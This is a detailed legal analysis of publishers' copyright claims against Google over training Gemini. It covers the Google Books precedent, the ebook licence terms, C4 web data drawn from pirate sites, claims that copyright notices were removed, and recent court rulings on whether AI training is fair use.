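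Publishers give Google complete ebook files so that it can deliver them to buyers through its shop, Google Play Books. Google Scholar is a search engine for academic writing. According to Hachette Book Group and the other plaintiffs, publishers give it access to the full text of millions of articles so that it can index them and send readers to a site where they can lawfully read them. Google's book programme does not accept journals, and Elsevier's five sample works are all journal articles, so if Google copied them, it probably got them through Scholar or from the web.

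### What the court decided about Google Books

The Authors Guild and several writers sued Google over the library scans in September 2005. The two sides later proposed a settlement that would have had Google pay rights holders and let it make much wider use of the scans. The trial court rejected it in March 2011 as unfair to authors who were not directly involved. In 2013 the same court ruled that the scanning was fair use, and the Second Circuit agreed on 16 October 2015. The Supreme Court declined to hear the authors' appeal in April 2016, according to a history of the case on Encyclopedia.pub.

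The appeals court first considered the search function, which lists the books that contain a user's search word and the number of times it appears in each. The court called this purpose "highly transformative" because the user receives information about the books rather than the books themselves. Google had to copy every page, since an index of half a book cannot show that a word is absent from the whole book. The court also gave weight to Google not letting the public read the complete copy.

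Snippets were a harder question because they display the author's own words. The court reasoned that they help a searcher decide whether a book is worth obtaining. A book might mention "Einstein" 39 times, for example, only because that is the name of the author's cat. Google had also made the snippets difficult to use as a substitute for reading:

- Each snippet was normally an eighth of a page, and a search for a term showed at most three from any book.
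- Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten.
- It showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems, where a few lines might be all the reader wanted.

The authors' lawyers had researchers search the plaintiffs' books for several weeks, but the researchers never recovered as much as 16% of a text, and most of what they recovered was scattered fragments. The court added that a continuous block of that size would have raised "a very different question".

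The judges accepted that Google Books would cost authors some sales. They imagined a student who needs the year Franklin Roosevelt contracted polio, finds it in a snippet and no longer needs the biography. That loss did not count against Google, because the student took only an unprotected fact. Other losses mattered only if they were significant. Google's profit motive did not outweigh its new purpose for the books and the fact that Google Books offered no real substitute for them.

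The authors also argued that Google had taken over a market where they could have sold licences. The court replied that the licences they cited let people read substantial parts of a book, whereas Google was supplying information about the book. An author has no exclusive right to supply that kind of information.

The authors also feared that hackers would steal the scans and put them online. The court agreed that a copier who unreasonably exposed books to that risk might lose a fair use defence, but it ruled for Google on the evidence. Google kept the scans on computers with no public internet access and protected them as it did its own confidential information. The authors' expert praised these arrangements, and nobody had identified a theft.

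Google also let each library download copies of the books that library had supplied, and libraries had downloaded at least 2.7 million. Their contracts required them to obey copyright law and to guard against wider distribution. The court said a library that misused its copies could be liable, but that the possibility of misuse was too speculative to hold against Google.

### The publishers' settlement

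The court did not rule on files that publishers had supplied. Five publishers (McGraw-Hill, Pearson, Penguin, John Wiley and Simon & Schuster) had sued separately over the library scans in October 2005, and they settled on 4 October 2012. The settlement let American publishers ask Google to remove their scanned books and journals. Those that left their works in could receive a digital copy for their own use. The parties kept the other terms confidential. The settlement did not need a judge's approval because it did not bind a class.

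The settlement did not decide whether scanning was fair use, and none of the three publishers in the Gemini suit was a plaintiff in the earlier one. Google might still point out that publishers could have withdrawn their books and did not. That would show, at most, that they tolerated a searchable index. A choice made in 2012 would be weak evidence that a publisher agreed to let Google train a commercial language model on its books a decade later.

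### Does the ruling cover training?

Google's best argument from the Second Circuit's 2015 decision is that the court approved using scanned books for more than helping people find them. Google had used the scans to build its ngrams tool, which charts how often a word or phrase appears in books over time. A historian can use it to see when writers stopped treating "the United States" as plural. The court counted this tool towards Google's transformative purpose and mentioned other research that used the scans to study syntax and literary style.

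Some early language models were little more than tables of counts of word sequences. If "is" follows "the United States" in 60 of 100 examples, a simple model gives it a probability of 0.6 as the next word. Gemini's training is far more elaborate, but it also derives statistics from text. Google can argue that if copying whole books to calculate such statistics is fair, doing the calculation on a larger scale should not make it unfair.

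Google's difficulty is that Gemini produces prose people may read instead of a book, while the ngrams tool produces a graph about a collection of books. The court repeatedly tied Google's new purpose to giving the public information about the originals, and said that someone who copies a work for a purpose unrelated to it needs to justify the copying. A judge could accept that training is analysis and still find that this reasoning does not extend to a model that generates text.

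The plaintiffs read the decision too narrowly. They say that scanning was fair use "only because" Google did it for search and snippets, and that Google Books depends on Google providing a free index "and nothing else". The court did not use those limiting words. It decided that the uses before it were lawful, but did not decide that every other use would be unlawful. The plaintiffs also leave out the ngrams tool, which already went beyond helping people find books.

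The decision gives a judge more a method than a direct answer. The judge would examine the purpose of each new copy, then how much of the book reaches the public and whether that can replace the original, so much depends on what Gemini reproduces. The earlier findings on security would not automatically protect Google, because they concerned scans in a closed system. If Google copied those scans into a training collection, it would have to show how it protected the new copies.

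Judge Preska would have to follow the 2015 decision because her court is in the Second Circuit. A judge in California could find it persuasive but would not be bound by it, so the decision could matter less if the court grants Google's request to move the case there. Judges elsewhere have since ruled on AI training itself, with mixed results.

### When a licensee infringes copyright

Google never had the authors' permission to scan the library books, so it must prove that any training on the scans was fair use. For a file that a publisher supplied, the court must first decide whether the contract allowed the copying. If it did, the publisher's infringement claim over that copy fails, and the court does not need to consider fair use. Otherwise, Google can still plead fair use, but it would be defending the use of a file it had accepted for another purpose.

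In American law, breaking a licence agreement may infringe copyright or only breach a contract, depending on which term is broken. Copying beyond the licence's limits may infringe, because the licence does not permit it. A licensee who stays within those limits but breaks a separate promise, such as a promise to pay on time, is usually liable only for breach of contract.

In *Gilliam v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1976), the Second Circuit considered whether permission to broadcast Monty Python's programmes included permission to cut them. The comedy group wrote scripts for the BBC under an agreement that restricted changes to them. The BBC licensed the programmes for American television, and ABC cut 24 minutes from a 90-minute broadcast, partly to make room for advertisements. ABC argued that it had bought the right to show the programmes. The court found that the group would probably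 succeed on its copyright claim, because the heavily cut version exceeded ABC's permission to broadcast, and the BBC could not pass on a right to edit that the writers had never given it.

The same court reached a different result in *Graham v. James* (1998), which concerned a computer program on a series of discs. The programmer complained that the publisher had not paid royalties or given proper credit. The court treated these duties as contractual promises rather than limits on the permission to copy, so the publisher's failure to keep them did not by itself make the copying infringement.

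The wording of Google's contracts could therefore decide this part of the case. If a publisher let Google copy its ebooks solely to sell them and show previews, a copy made for training would fall outside that permission, much like ABC's edit. But the contract might have let Google use the files to run and improve its services, with a separate promise to consult the publisher about new products. If Google then trained a model without consulting the publisher, the publisher might have only a contract claim, and none of the four counts in the Gemini suit is for breach of contract.

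Publishers cannot win just by showing that nobody was thinking about Gemini when they signed. In *Boosey & Hawkes v. Walt Disney* (1998), the Second Circuit considered a 1939 licence that let Disney use Igor Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring* in the film *Fantasia*. Disney later sold the film on videocassette. The court held that if the words of the licence were broad enough to cover the new format, it was up to Stravinsky to negotiate an exception. However, the extension from cinema to home video was much smaller than one from an ebook shop to a model that writes competing books, and people in 1939 could foresee some form of home viewing.

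When both sides accept that a licence exists but dispute its scope, the Second Circuit requires the copyright owner to prove that the copying fell outside it. For the library scans, however, Google has to prove fair use. The plaintiffs may therefore start from a weaker position on the files supplied for search and sale, which they describe as the clearest abuse of trust.

### What the contracts permit

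The plaintiffs say publishers supplied works to all three services for "limited" purposes, but they quote no contract clauses in their account of those services. The public rules for Google's book programme do not settle the matter. They require publishers to have the right to submit their books and refer to separate terms that a publisher signs when it opens an account. Larger publishers may also have negotiated their own terms, since the plaintiffs say Google's partners negotiated with it over permitted uses for decades.

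At a hearing in the California case on 20 February 2026, Google's lawyer David Kramer argued that its licences allowed it to use uploaded works to develop and improve existing services. Courthouse News Service's *Authors, illustrators push for copyright owner class in case against Google AI* (2026) reports that Kramer acknowledged the language was sweeping but said it was clear and that Google did not need to ask for consent. Judge Eumi Lee, who is hearing the case, said that reading the language had "set me on my heels".

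That argument would help Google a good deal if the Play Books contracts contained the same language. But Kramer was discussing works uploaded to Google generally, and one plaintiff was an illustrator who had uploaded artwork. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (2026) describes a large collection of licences covering many platforms. The terms for a person who posts a picture may differ considerably from those for a publisher that sells ebooks.

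Even similar wording would be open to dispute. Gemini did not exist when many publishers signed up, so they could say that training it did not improve an "existing" service. Google could reply that it has since built Gemini into Search and other products that did exist. The publishers would then question whether a right to improve the bookshop extends to all of Google's other products.

*Google licensing deals complicate certification of US AI-training case* (Miller, 2026) reports that Google also told Judge Lee it had acquired the books and images legitimately. Lawful acquisition would distinguish the publishers' files from pirated copies, which some courts have treated more harshly, but it would not show that Google could use the files for whatever purpose it chose.

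Some of Google's contracts mention AI, according to the lawyers for the authors and artists in the California case. Their *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Class Certification* (Weaver, Saveri and colleagues, 2025) proposed leaving out of the class any works covered by agreements that expressly let Google use them with its "artificial intelligence and machine learning technologies". Publishers could argue that Google knew how to ask for this right, and that a contract without such words does not grant it. Google could repeat its position that it pays for access and does not need a licence to train. A company representative also put that position to British lawmakers, according to Press Gazette.

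Google can therefore argue that its contracts permit training and that, even if they do not, training is fair use.

### What Google's staff allegedly wrote

Hachette Book Group and its co-plaintiffs say Google's own employees doubted that the company could use the publishers' files. They say an internal warning called the use of publisher-provided books from Google Play Books "highly problematic for Google" and mentioned "$10Bs-$100Bs in potential fines". Another document predicted that publishers would see training on their books as infringement and might sue or withdraw their titles from the store.

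A further analysis listed "Restrictive licenses for certain partner Books content" among the problems, along with a "heightened risk around fair use defenses". The plaintiffs add that copyright owners had told Google it could not use their works outside the programmes they had supplied them for. The plaintiffs do not name those owners or give dates for the objections.

If the quotations are accurate, they make it harder for Google to say that nobody had noticed the issue. They matter most to the claim that the infringement was wilful. They could also affect the contract dispute, because a court may consider how the parties understood ambiguous wording, and Google's staff seem to have thought that some of the licences were restrictive.

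But the same phrase refers to "certain" content, which suggests that other licences may have been broader. Companies also ask employees to identify what could go wrong even when they expect to win, so a list of risks is not an admission that the planned conduct is illegal. The word "fines" is imprecise too, because a copyright owner who wins a civil case receives damages, while fines go to the state. The writer may have been giving a rough estimate of exposure rather than a considered legal opinion.

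All three documents, as the plaintiffs describe them, concern Play Books. They do not show that Google had similar doubts about Scholar articles or library scans. They also do not prove that Google went ahead with the training. For that, the plaintiffs rely on their own allegation and on the lead engineer's remark about not doing deals for data Google already had.

### Where the documents may have come from

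The plaintiffs do not explain how they obtained this material. The California case is the most likely source, because Google had to give the authors' lawyers internal records there and make employees available for depositions, which are sworn questioning before trial. In their motion of October 2025, Weaver, Saveri and colleagues identified Andrew Dai as Gemini's lead engineer and cited a deposition. The New York plaintiffs attribute their quotation to Gemini's lead engineer but do not name the engineer.

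The second overlap concerns an early AI developer at Google. The California lawyers introduced a warning from Geoffrey Hinton, whom they called "Google's early AI developer", in a passage about Google's race with its competitors. Redactions hide the words of the warning. In the Gemini complaint, the plaintiffs quote an unnamed early AI developer at Google who feared that competition would lead the company to bypass "responsibility and ethical practice". These similarities suggest that the quotations may come from the same record, but neither side has publicly confirmed this.

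If they do, Google would have trouble disputing that the documents are genuine and would probably argue about their context and meaning. It has not publicly explained the Play Books warnings. In the California case, the authors' lawyers say that Google's witnesses claimed legal privilege when asked about one of the redacted decisions. The Association of American Publishers repeated the Play Books quotations when it announced the Gemini suit, but that does not independently confirm them.

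The publishers will also need evidence of which copies Google used. The text of *Presumed Innocent* is much the same in a library scan, an ebook file and a pirated copy, though a scan might contain errors that the publisher's file does not. Kramer told Judge Lee that Google did not keep lists of the individual works it used to train Gemini. Lesley Weaver, a lawyer for the authors, found this implausible and compared the training data to a recipe whose ingredients Google was tracking.

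The two sides had already been arguing about this for months. In an October 2025 joint letter in *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2025), they told the court that they could not agree on which datasets Google should produce and confirm it had used. If records of each file's origin survive, they may help the publishers more than the internal warnings do.

### Which models the allegation covers

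The plaintiffs say that Google used works from the three services to train "early iterations" of the Gemini models. They define "Gemini models" broadly enough that these could be LaMDA or PaLM. They also allege that Google copies its training material again for each new model, but they offer no document showing that the current version was trained on Play Books files. Google may have stopped using those files after its staff raised concerns. That would weaken the case for an injunction on this count, though it would not excuse the earlier copying.

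The copying may also be too old to sue over. Copyright owners have three years to sue after a claim arises, and Google introduced LaMDA in 2021 and PaLM in 2022. In the Second Circuit, the period begins when the owner discovers the infringement or should have discovered it with reasonable care. The plaintiffs say Google never told publishers what it was doing with their files. Google could answer that the first complaint in the California case, filed on 11 July 2023, put the industry on notice. The publishers filed the Gemini suit one day short of three years later.

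## Text taken from the web and the removal of copyright notices

In their second count, the plaintiffs allege that Google itself downloaded archives of scraped web pages, and that some of those pages contained books and articles from pirate sites and subscription libraries. Much of the evidence is public, because Google described its early training data in research papers and outsiders later examined part of that data. The papers date from 2019 to 2022, before Google released any model under the Gemini name.

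### From Common Crawl to LaMDA

The alleged path from the web to Gemini's training data starts with Common Crawl, a nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007. Each of its monthly archives typically holds more than two billion web pages, and anyone can download it for free. The organisation told The Washington Post (2023) that it tries to prioritise reputable sites but does not try to avoid copyrighted material.

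Google researchers filtered the text of the April 2019 archive to make C4 (Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus). *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) reports that most of the raw text was not natural language. The researchers removed clutter, discarded pages with offensive words, placeholder text or signs of computer code, and kept only pages that software judged at least 99% likely to be in English. They trained an earlier Google model, T5, on C4 and released the dataset.

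Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with the unfiltered English text from the same archive. Filtering cut the number of pages from 1.1 billion to 365 million and the number of tokens from 1.4 trillion to 156 billion, a loss of almost nine-tenths of the text.

C4 then became part of Infiniset, the training set for LaMDA. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) reports that half of Infiniset was conversation from public forums. C4, Wikipedia and documents about programming each supplied 12.5%, and other web pages made up the rest.

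The plaintiffs calculate that 12.5% of Infiniset's 2.97 billion documents is about 371 million. That is close to the 365 million pages in C4, so Google may have used the whole dataset. But the percentages may not be shares of documents. They are all simple fractions (a half, an eighth, a sixteenth), which suggests that engineers chose how much weight to give each source in training. Google also counted LaMDA's 1.12 billion dialogues separately from its documents. If 12.5% refers instead to LaMDA's 1.56 trillion words, C4's share would be 195 billion words. C4 contains fewer words than that, so Google would have trained the model on some pages more than once.

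On either reading, Google put C4 into LaMDA's training set. In the figure of 371 million, each "document" is the text of a single web page, not a book.

### Which sites are in C4

The plaintiffs' main figures match those in The Washington Post's analysis of April 2023, which ranked the sites in C4 by how many tokens each contributed. Google's patent site came first, Wikipedia second and Scribd, a subscription library, third. The site b-ok.org ranked 190th. It was a web address of the pirate collection Z-Library, and the US Justice Department has since seized it. The newspaper also found at least 27 other sites that the US government had identified as markets for piracy and counterfeits, though some of those may have sold fake goods rather than copied books.

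Hachette Book Group and the other plaintiffs name two more pirate sites, OceanofPDF and WeLib (formerly PDF Drive), and say that both hold many of the sample works. They also say that Common Crawl scrapes Library Genesis and Sci-Hub, two of the best-known pirate collections, but they do not say that text from either got through Google's filters into C4.

The copyright symbol appears more than 200 million times in C4. The plaintiffs call this telling, but it is poor evidence of piracy because many lawful websites put the symbol at the foot of every page. The count does show that Google was working with a lot of copyrighted text, which almost any large collection from the modern web contains.

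Scribd is a different case because it has licences for the books it lends. The plaintiffs say that Common Crawl bypassed Scribd's subscription requirement and broke its terms. They do not explain how a crawler without a subscription reached the text, which could matter if Scribd showed long passages to any visitor. But Scribd's licence to show a book to readers does not let Google copy it, so Google would still have to rely on fair use.

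### How much book text C4 could hold

Neither audit counted the books in C4, but the ranking limits how many could have come from b-ok.org. At least 189 sites contributed as much text or more, so b-ok.org supplied at most 1/190 of the 156 billion tokens, or about 820 million. That would be enough for roughly 8,200 complete books of 100,000 tokens each. The real number is probably far lower, because the sites at the top of the ranking contributed much more text than those near number 190. The plaintiffs put Z-Library's full collection at more than 11 million books.

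Much of the text from pirate sites may come from pages about the books rather than from the books themselves. The average page in C4 has only about 430 tokens, roughly a page of print. Google made C4 from the text of HTML web pages, whereas pirate sites commonly offer a book as a separate PDF or ebook file. A page for *The Fifth Season* might therefore contribute the title, the author's name and a plot description, but none of the novel.

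The plaintiffs could check whether particular titles are in C4 by searching the copy that Dodge and colleagues published, which anyone can download. They say in the complaint that Z-Library holds all 17 sample works, which shows that the works were available to scrape, but they don't quote any passage from those works as it appears in C4. At least one of the works, the ninth edition of James Stewart's *Calculus: Early Transcendentals*, cannot be in C4 because it came out in 2020, after Common Crawl had made the archive used for C4.

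Scribd is a more likely source of long passages because of its size. C4 also contains a lot of scholarly writing, and its 25 largest sites include the journal publishers PLOS, Frontiers and Springer. The audit describes this material as open access, meaning free for anyone to read, so its presence in C4 does not by itself show that Google copied articles from behind Elsevier's paywall.

A book's copyright owner can sue over a single unauthorised copy. The size of C4 matters more to the plaintiffs' claim that Google copied millions of works. Even if C4 contained only books, it could hold only about 1.6 million at 100,000 tokens each. If Google copied millions of books, most must have come from its own services or other web scrapes.

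The newspaper's analysis may also help Google argue that the plaintiffs sued too late. More than three years before the suit, publishers could use it to see what was in C4 and search for individual websites. Google could argue that a reasonably careful publisher would have discovered the copying then. The plaintiffs could answer that later downloads were new infringements, but they would need evidence of those downloads, since the C4 researchers describe using only one monthly archive.

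### What Google has disclosed since 2023

Much less is publicly known about the training data for Google's models after LaMDA, and the plaintiffs blame this on the secrecy that Google's head of AI allegedly ordered in early 2023. They say Google trained PaLM 2, announced in 2023, on nearly five times as much text as the model before it, including written works and "web documents". They also say Google disclosed that year that it was using its own search crawler to collect text for Bard and future models.

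Google's later model cards, the short technical summaries it releases with its models, describe the training data only by type. The November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro lists publicly available datasets, material collected by crawlers, licensed data, user data, synthetic data, and datasets that Google acquires or generates in the course of its business. C4 would fit the first category, and publishers' ebook files might conceivably fit the last, but the card names neither.

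The plaintiffs infer that it is "probable" that each version of Gemini trained on more and better text than the one before, because Google says each version performs better and better models generally need more and better text. This is a reasonable guess about quantity, but it is weaker evidence that the text came from pirate sites, because Google could have added lawful material and blocked known pirate addresses in the meantime. The plaintiffs reply that they cannot be more specific because of Google's secrecy, and a judge may accept that at this stage, before Google has had to hand over its records.

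The plaintiffs also cite reporting that Google ignored several publishers' instructions not to scrape their sites for AI. These instructions usually sit in a robots.txt file. In December 2025, in the media company Ziff Davis's case against OpenAI, Judge Sidney Stein ruled that ignoring such a file does not break the law against circumventing technical locks. He compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign (Sookman, 2025). The Gemini plaintiffs have not made a claim under that law, so they do not need to overcome the ruling. Evidence that Google ignored the instructions could still help them show that it acted wilfully.

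### Why it matters how Google got pirated text

According to the published papers, Google downloaded a general archive of the web that included text from pirate sites, and its filters did not remove all of that text. The plaintiffs' phrase "known pirate sites" suggests instead that Google chose those sites. Anthropic did deliberately download whole pirate libraries to get books, and the judge in *Bartz* refused to excuse those copies.

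A company that copies a pirated novel has made an unauthorised copy, and believing the text was lawful is not a defence to infringement. Taking the novel in a bulk download of web pages rather than from a pirate site would therefore not defeat the second count, but it could affect fair use. A developer that goes to a pirate site for a particular book is avoiding a purchase it could have made, whereas one that downloads two billion assorted pages can say that it wanted examples of ordinary English and had no practical way to buy the pages one at a time. The difference also affects wilfulness, because it is harder to show that Google knew about any particular book in an archive of that size.

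The plaintiffs have a good answer to part of this, which is that Google filtered the archive. Its researchers wrote rules to exclude offensive words, computer code and Latin placeholder text, but described no rule to exclude pirate sites. Google also handles copyright owners' requests to take down infringing material, so it may already have had the information to list the worst sites. If emails show that someone proposed such a list and Google rejected it, the case would look much more like *Bartz*. If nobody thought of it in 2019, when C4 was a research project, the plaintiffs could show carelessness at most with that dataset.

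### What section 1202(b) requires

The fourth count concerns the alleged removal of authors' names and copyright notices after Google had the text. It relies on section 1202, which Congress passed in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Bersh (2026), in *Beyond Infringement* (*Stanford Law Review*), writes that the section's purpose was to update copyright for the internet by making sure users knew the terms attached to a work. Crusey (2025), in *Section 1202(b) and AI*, writes that lawyers seldom used the provision until the recent suits against AI developers. It has become attractive partly because it offers damages separate from those for infringement.

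The plaintiffs rely on section 1202(b)(1), which prohibits removing or altering copyright management information without the owner's authority. To violate it, Google must have removed the information on purpose and known, or had reason to know, that this would aid or hide an infringement. Lawyers call this two-part requirement double scienter.

If an employee deletes the copyright page from every ebook so that a chatbot will not reveal where its answers came from, the employee has probably met both conditions. If the employee instead runs a program that deletes every short line, and some of those lines are copyright notices, the notices are also missing from the training set, but the employee may not have intended to remove them.

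### How the filters treated copyright notices

C4's filters resemble the program that deletes short lines. Raffel and colleagues kept a line only if it had at least three words and ended with a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. The plaintiffs quote another rule, which removed any line containing "terms of use" or "privacy policy". Some invented lines show how these rules would treat an ordinary book:

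| Line in the source text | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| © 2015 Jane Smith | Removed | No closing punctuation |
| By Jane Smith | Removed | No closing punctuation |
| Copyright © 2015 by Jane Smith. All rights reserved. | Kept | Long enough and ends with a full stop |
| See our terms of use before copying this work. | Removed | Contains "terms of use" |

The researchers also deleted all but one copy of any repeated three-sentence passage. Publishers print much the same legal warning in thousands of books, so this rule could leave the warning in one book and delete it from all the others.

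These rules removed notices unevenly and for reasons unrelated to copyright. C4 still contains 200 million copyright symbols, more than one for every two pages, which is hard to reconcile with a systematic effort to strip out copyright notices. This is a particular difficulty for the plaintiffs because they use the same number to show that C4 is full of protected works. Google also published the main filtering rules in 2019, more than three years before the alleged order to stop discussing training data, so it seems unlikely that the company was trying to hide what it had done.

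The rule about "terms of use" is the plaintiffs' best example from C4, because it picked out lines by their subject, and the conditions for using a work can count as copyright management information. But the rule treated privacy policies the same way, and the plaintiffs complain mainly about missing names, notices and publication details.

The fourth count covers both C4 and works that Hachette Book Group and its co-plaintiffs say Google took from Google Books and its other services and stripped of the information. Nothing public shows how Google prepared those files. A program that found and cut copyright pages would be much stronger evidence than C4's punctuation rule, but the plaintiffs have so far offered no document about one. They infer Google's motive from its later secrecy and from the effects of removal, which they say made the sources harder to trace and Gemini less likely to name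 an author.

### How courts have treated similar claims

Courts have been reluctant to treat a side effect as intentional removal. Loeb & Loeb's *Beaulier v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) describes the closest case, an August ruling in the Northern District of California. Austin Beaulier, an artist who makes 3D models, said Meta had removed his name, his licence terms and a "NoAI" tag when it converted his files into a format for AI training. The judge accepted that these were copyright management information and that Meta had grounds to know it was removing them. But Meta had put every file through the same process to make it usable, and the judge compared the loss to that caused by a website cropping photographs into thumbnails. Beaulier may try again with a revised complaint. Google could make nearly the same argument about C4.

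The plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta* got further because they alleged a specific motive. They said Meta knew its Llama models were especially prone to memorise and repeat copyright information unless it removed that information from the training data. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria let the claim proceed in March 2025 on the theory that Meta was concealing its own infringement. He did not accept that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Meta intended to help anyone else infringe.

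That distinction became important three months later. After ruling that Meta's training was fair use, Chhabria also dismissed the claim about copyright notices, as Farella Braun + Martel's *Fair Use Ruling Undermines Related DMCA Claim* explains. If the training was lawful, Meta had no infringement to conceal. The Gemini plaintiffs would lose their claim about copyright notices in the same way if Google won on fair use and concealment were their only theory.

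The plaintiffs' other theory, which concerns infringement by users, has done better in New York. Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI had removed copyright information while building its training datasets. Judge Stein let the claim go ahead because Ziff Davis had adequately alleged that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that the removal could help its users infringe. Such a claim might survive a ruling that training is fair use, since a user who publishes a copied passage may be infringing even if the developer was not. The Gemini plaintiffs point to the passage from Mankiw's textbook, which they say Gemini produced without naming Mankiw or Cengage. Stein's decision does not bind Judge Preska, who sits in the same court, and he assumed that Ziff Davis's allegations were true without deciding whether they were.

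Publishers have also had to show that missing notices harmed them. In November 2024, another judge in the New York court dismissed the news site Raw Story's claim against OpenAI because Raw Story could not show that ChatGPT had reproduced its articles without the notices. Debevoise's *Journalists’ Lack of Harm Fatal to DMCA Claims Against AI Developer* (2024) reports that the use of the articles in training data was not enough to show harm. Levi and Broitman's *Digital Millennium Copyright Act Claims in AI-Training Cases* (2024) discusses that ruling alongside one by a different judge in the same court, who allowed part of a similar suit by The Intercept to continue. The Gemini plaintiffs are better placed than Raw Story was because they can show at least one long passage of output.

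The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, was the first appeals court to rule on a claim of this kind against an AI company. Programmers had sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over tools that, they said, reproduced their code without credit. Judge Eric Miller (2026) wrote the panel's September 2026 opinion in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, which found that the programmers had shown enough risk of harm to sue but rejected their claim. The panel reasoned that an AI tool that writes new code without a notice has not removed the notice from an existing copy, because the new code never had one. Mullin (2026) welcomed the decision for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* as a refusal to expand a narrow law. Bersh had read the law more broadly, as requiring anyone who copies a work to copy its notices too.

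The *GitHub* decision does not resolve the Gemini plaintiffs' main argument, which is that Google removed copyright notices before training, from copies it already had. The Ninth Circuit declined to consider that theory because the programmers had forfeited it. The ruling would matter more if the Gemini case moved to California, where it is binding. The plaintiffs could not then treat Gemini's failure to credit Mankiw as a removal in itself, but they could still use the passage as evidence that removing notices from the training data helped users infringe.

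## What courts have ruled on training as fair use

If Google's training was fair use, the third count fails and the claim about missing copyright notices is much weaker. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reported that American courts had not settled that question by 5 November 2026. In June 2025, two judges in California ruled that training language models on books was fair use. In September 2026, an appeals court in Philadelphia rejected a fair use defense for training a legal search tool. Both sides in the Gemini suit can also cite *Warhol* and *Hachette v. Internet Archive*, two recent decisions that limit what counts as transformative use, though neither involved AI.

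| Case | Court and date | Holding | Must Judge Preska follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Warhol v. Goldsmith* | Supreme Court, May 2023 | Licensing a portrait based on a photograph to a magazine was not transformative enough for the first factor to favour it | Yes |
| *Hachette v. Internet Archive* | Second Circuit, September 2024 | Lending scanned books online without permission was not fair use | Yes |
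| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Northern District of California, June 2025 | Training on books was fair use, but building a library of pirated copies was not | No |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Northern District of California, June 2025 | Training on 13 authors' books was fair use on the evidence they presented | No |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Third Circuit, September 2026 | Training a rival legal search tool on Westlaw's summaries was not fair use | No |

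### *Bartz*: training and the pirated library

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic in August 2024. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites and later bought millions of printed books, which it cut from their bindings, scanned and threw away. It kept the files in a central library and drew on them to train versions of Claude. In his opinion of 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup treated the training, the scanning and the pirated library as separate uses.

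Alsup thought the training was clearly fair use. He compared Claude to a reader who studies good books to write something different, and he accepted that Anthropic needed to copy whole works to train it. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies of their writing, and Alsup said it would have been a different case if they had.

He ruled the scanning fair use on the narrower ground that it replaced each printed copy with a more convenient digital one. Anthropic owned the printed books, destroyed them after scanning and did not share the digital copies.

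Anthropic argued that its downloads of pirated books should be excused because they were for training. But it had kept the files as a permanent collection, including books it had decided not to train on. Alsup refused to treat them all as training copies, and he doubted that any later use could justify taking a pirated copy of a book that was on sale. Only Anthropic had asked for judgment, so he did not formally find it liable for the pirated library. He sent that part of the case to trial, but the two sides settled first.

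### *Kadrey*: a win on a thin record

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a suit by 13 authors over Meta's Llama models. Meta had looked into buying licences, then downloaded the books from large pirate collections, commonly called "shadow libraries". Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative. He reasoned that people read the books for entertainment or instruction, whereas Meta had used them to build a tool that could translate, write computer code or edit an email. He also accepted the copying of whole books, because a model learns more from a whole book than from half of one.

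The judges disagreed about downloads from pirate sites. Chhabria treated each download as the first step of training and judged it by the purpose of the training. He thought the source could still count against Meta, for example if Meta's downloading had helped keep the pirate libraries going, but the authors had no evidence of that. *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs*, a comparison of the rulings by the law firm Fenwick, identifies this as one of two important differences. The other is market dilution, which Chhabria took seriously and Alsup did not.

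Meta won a narrow victory in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025) in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Even with prompts designed to extract the text, the experts could not get Llama to produce more than 50 words from any of the authors' books. The authors had also done little to prove the kind of market harm that Judge Chhabria considered most serious. He wrote that he was finding only that these authors had argued the case badly, not that Meta's training was lawful, and that he expected unlicensed training to be illegal in many circumstances. The case was not a class action, so the ruling affected only the 13 authors who brought it.

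Both judges tied their conclusions to the facts before them, as the law firm Skadden also observed in *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025). Google has a considerable advantage because it can cite two rulings that training on books is transformative. The Gemini plaintiffs can answer that one set of authors did not allege infringing output and the other could not show any of substance.

### The delayed appeals in California

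No appeals court has reviewed either ruling. A losing party normally cannot appeal until the case ends. A trial judge can allow an earlier appeal on an important and debatable legal question, if the appeals court agrees to hear it. Anthropic asked Alsup for this permission in July 2025, arguing that the Ninth Circuit should give guidance before a trial that the court might have to repeat, according to IPWatchdog's *Anthropic Asks Judge Alsup’s Permission to File Interlocutory Appeal* (2025). The settlement ended the dispute before the Ninth Circuit could rule.

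In June 2026, the *Kadrey* plaintiffs asked Judge Chhabria to let them appeal to the Ninth Circuit before the case ended. They wanted it to decide whether Meta's downloading from shadow libraries for training was fair use, and they pointed to the conflict between the two California rulings. They did not seek review of Chhabria's finding that their evidence of dilution was too weak (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Kadrey asks Judge Chhabria to certify for interlocutory appeal to 9th Circuit*, 2026). Chhabria had already warned them that the Ninth Circuit seldom takes such appeals, and Meta opposed the request on 22 June.

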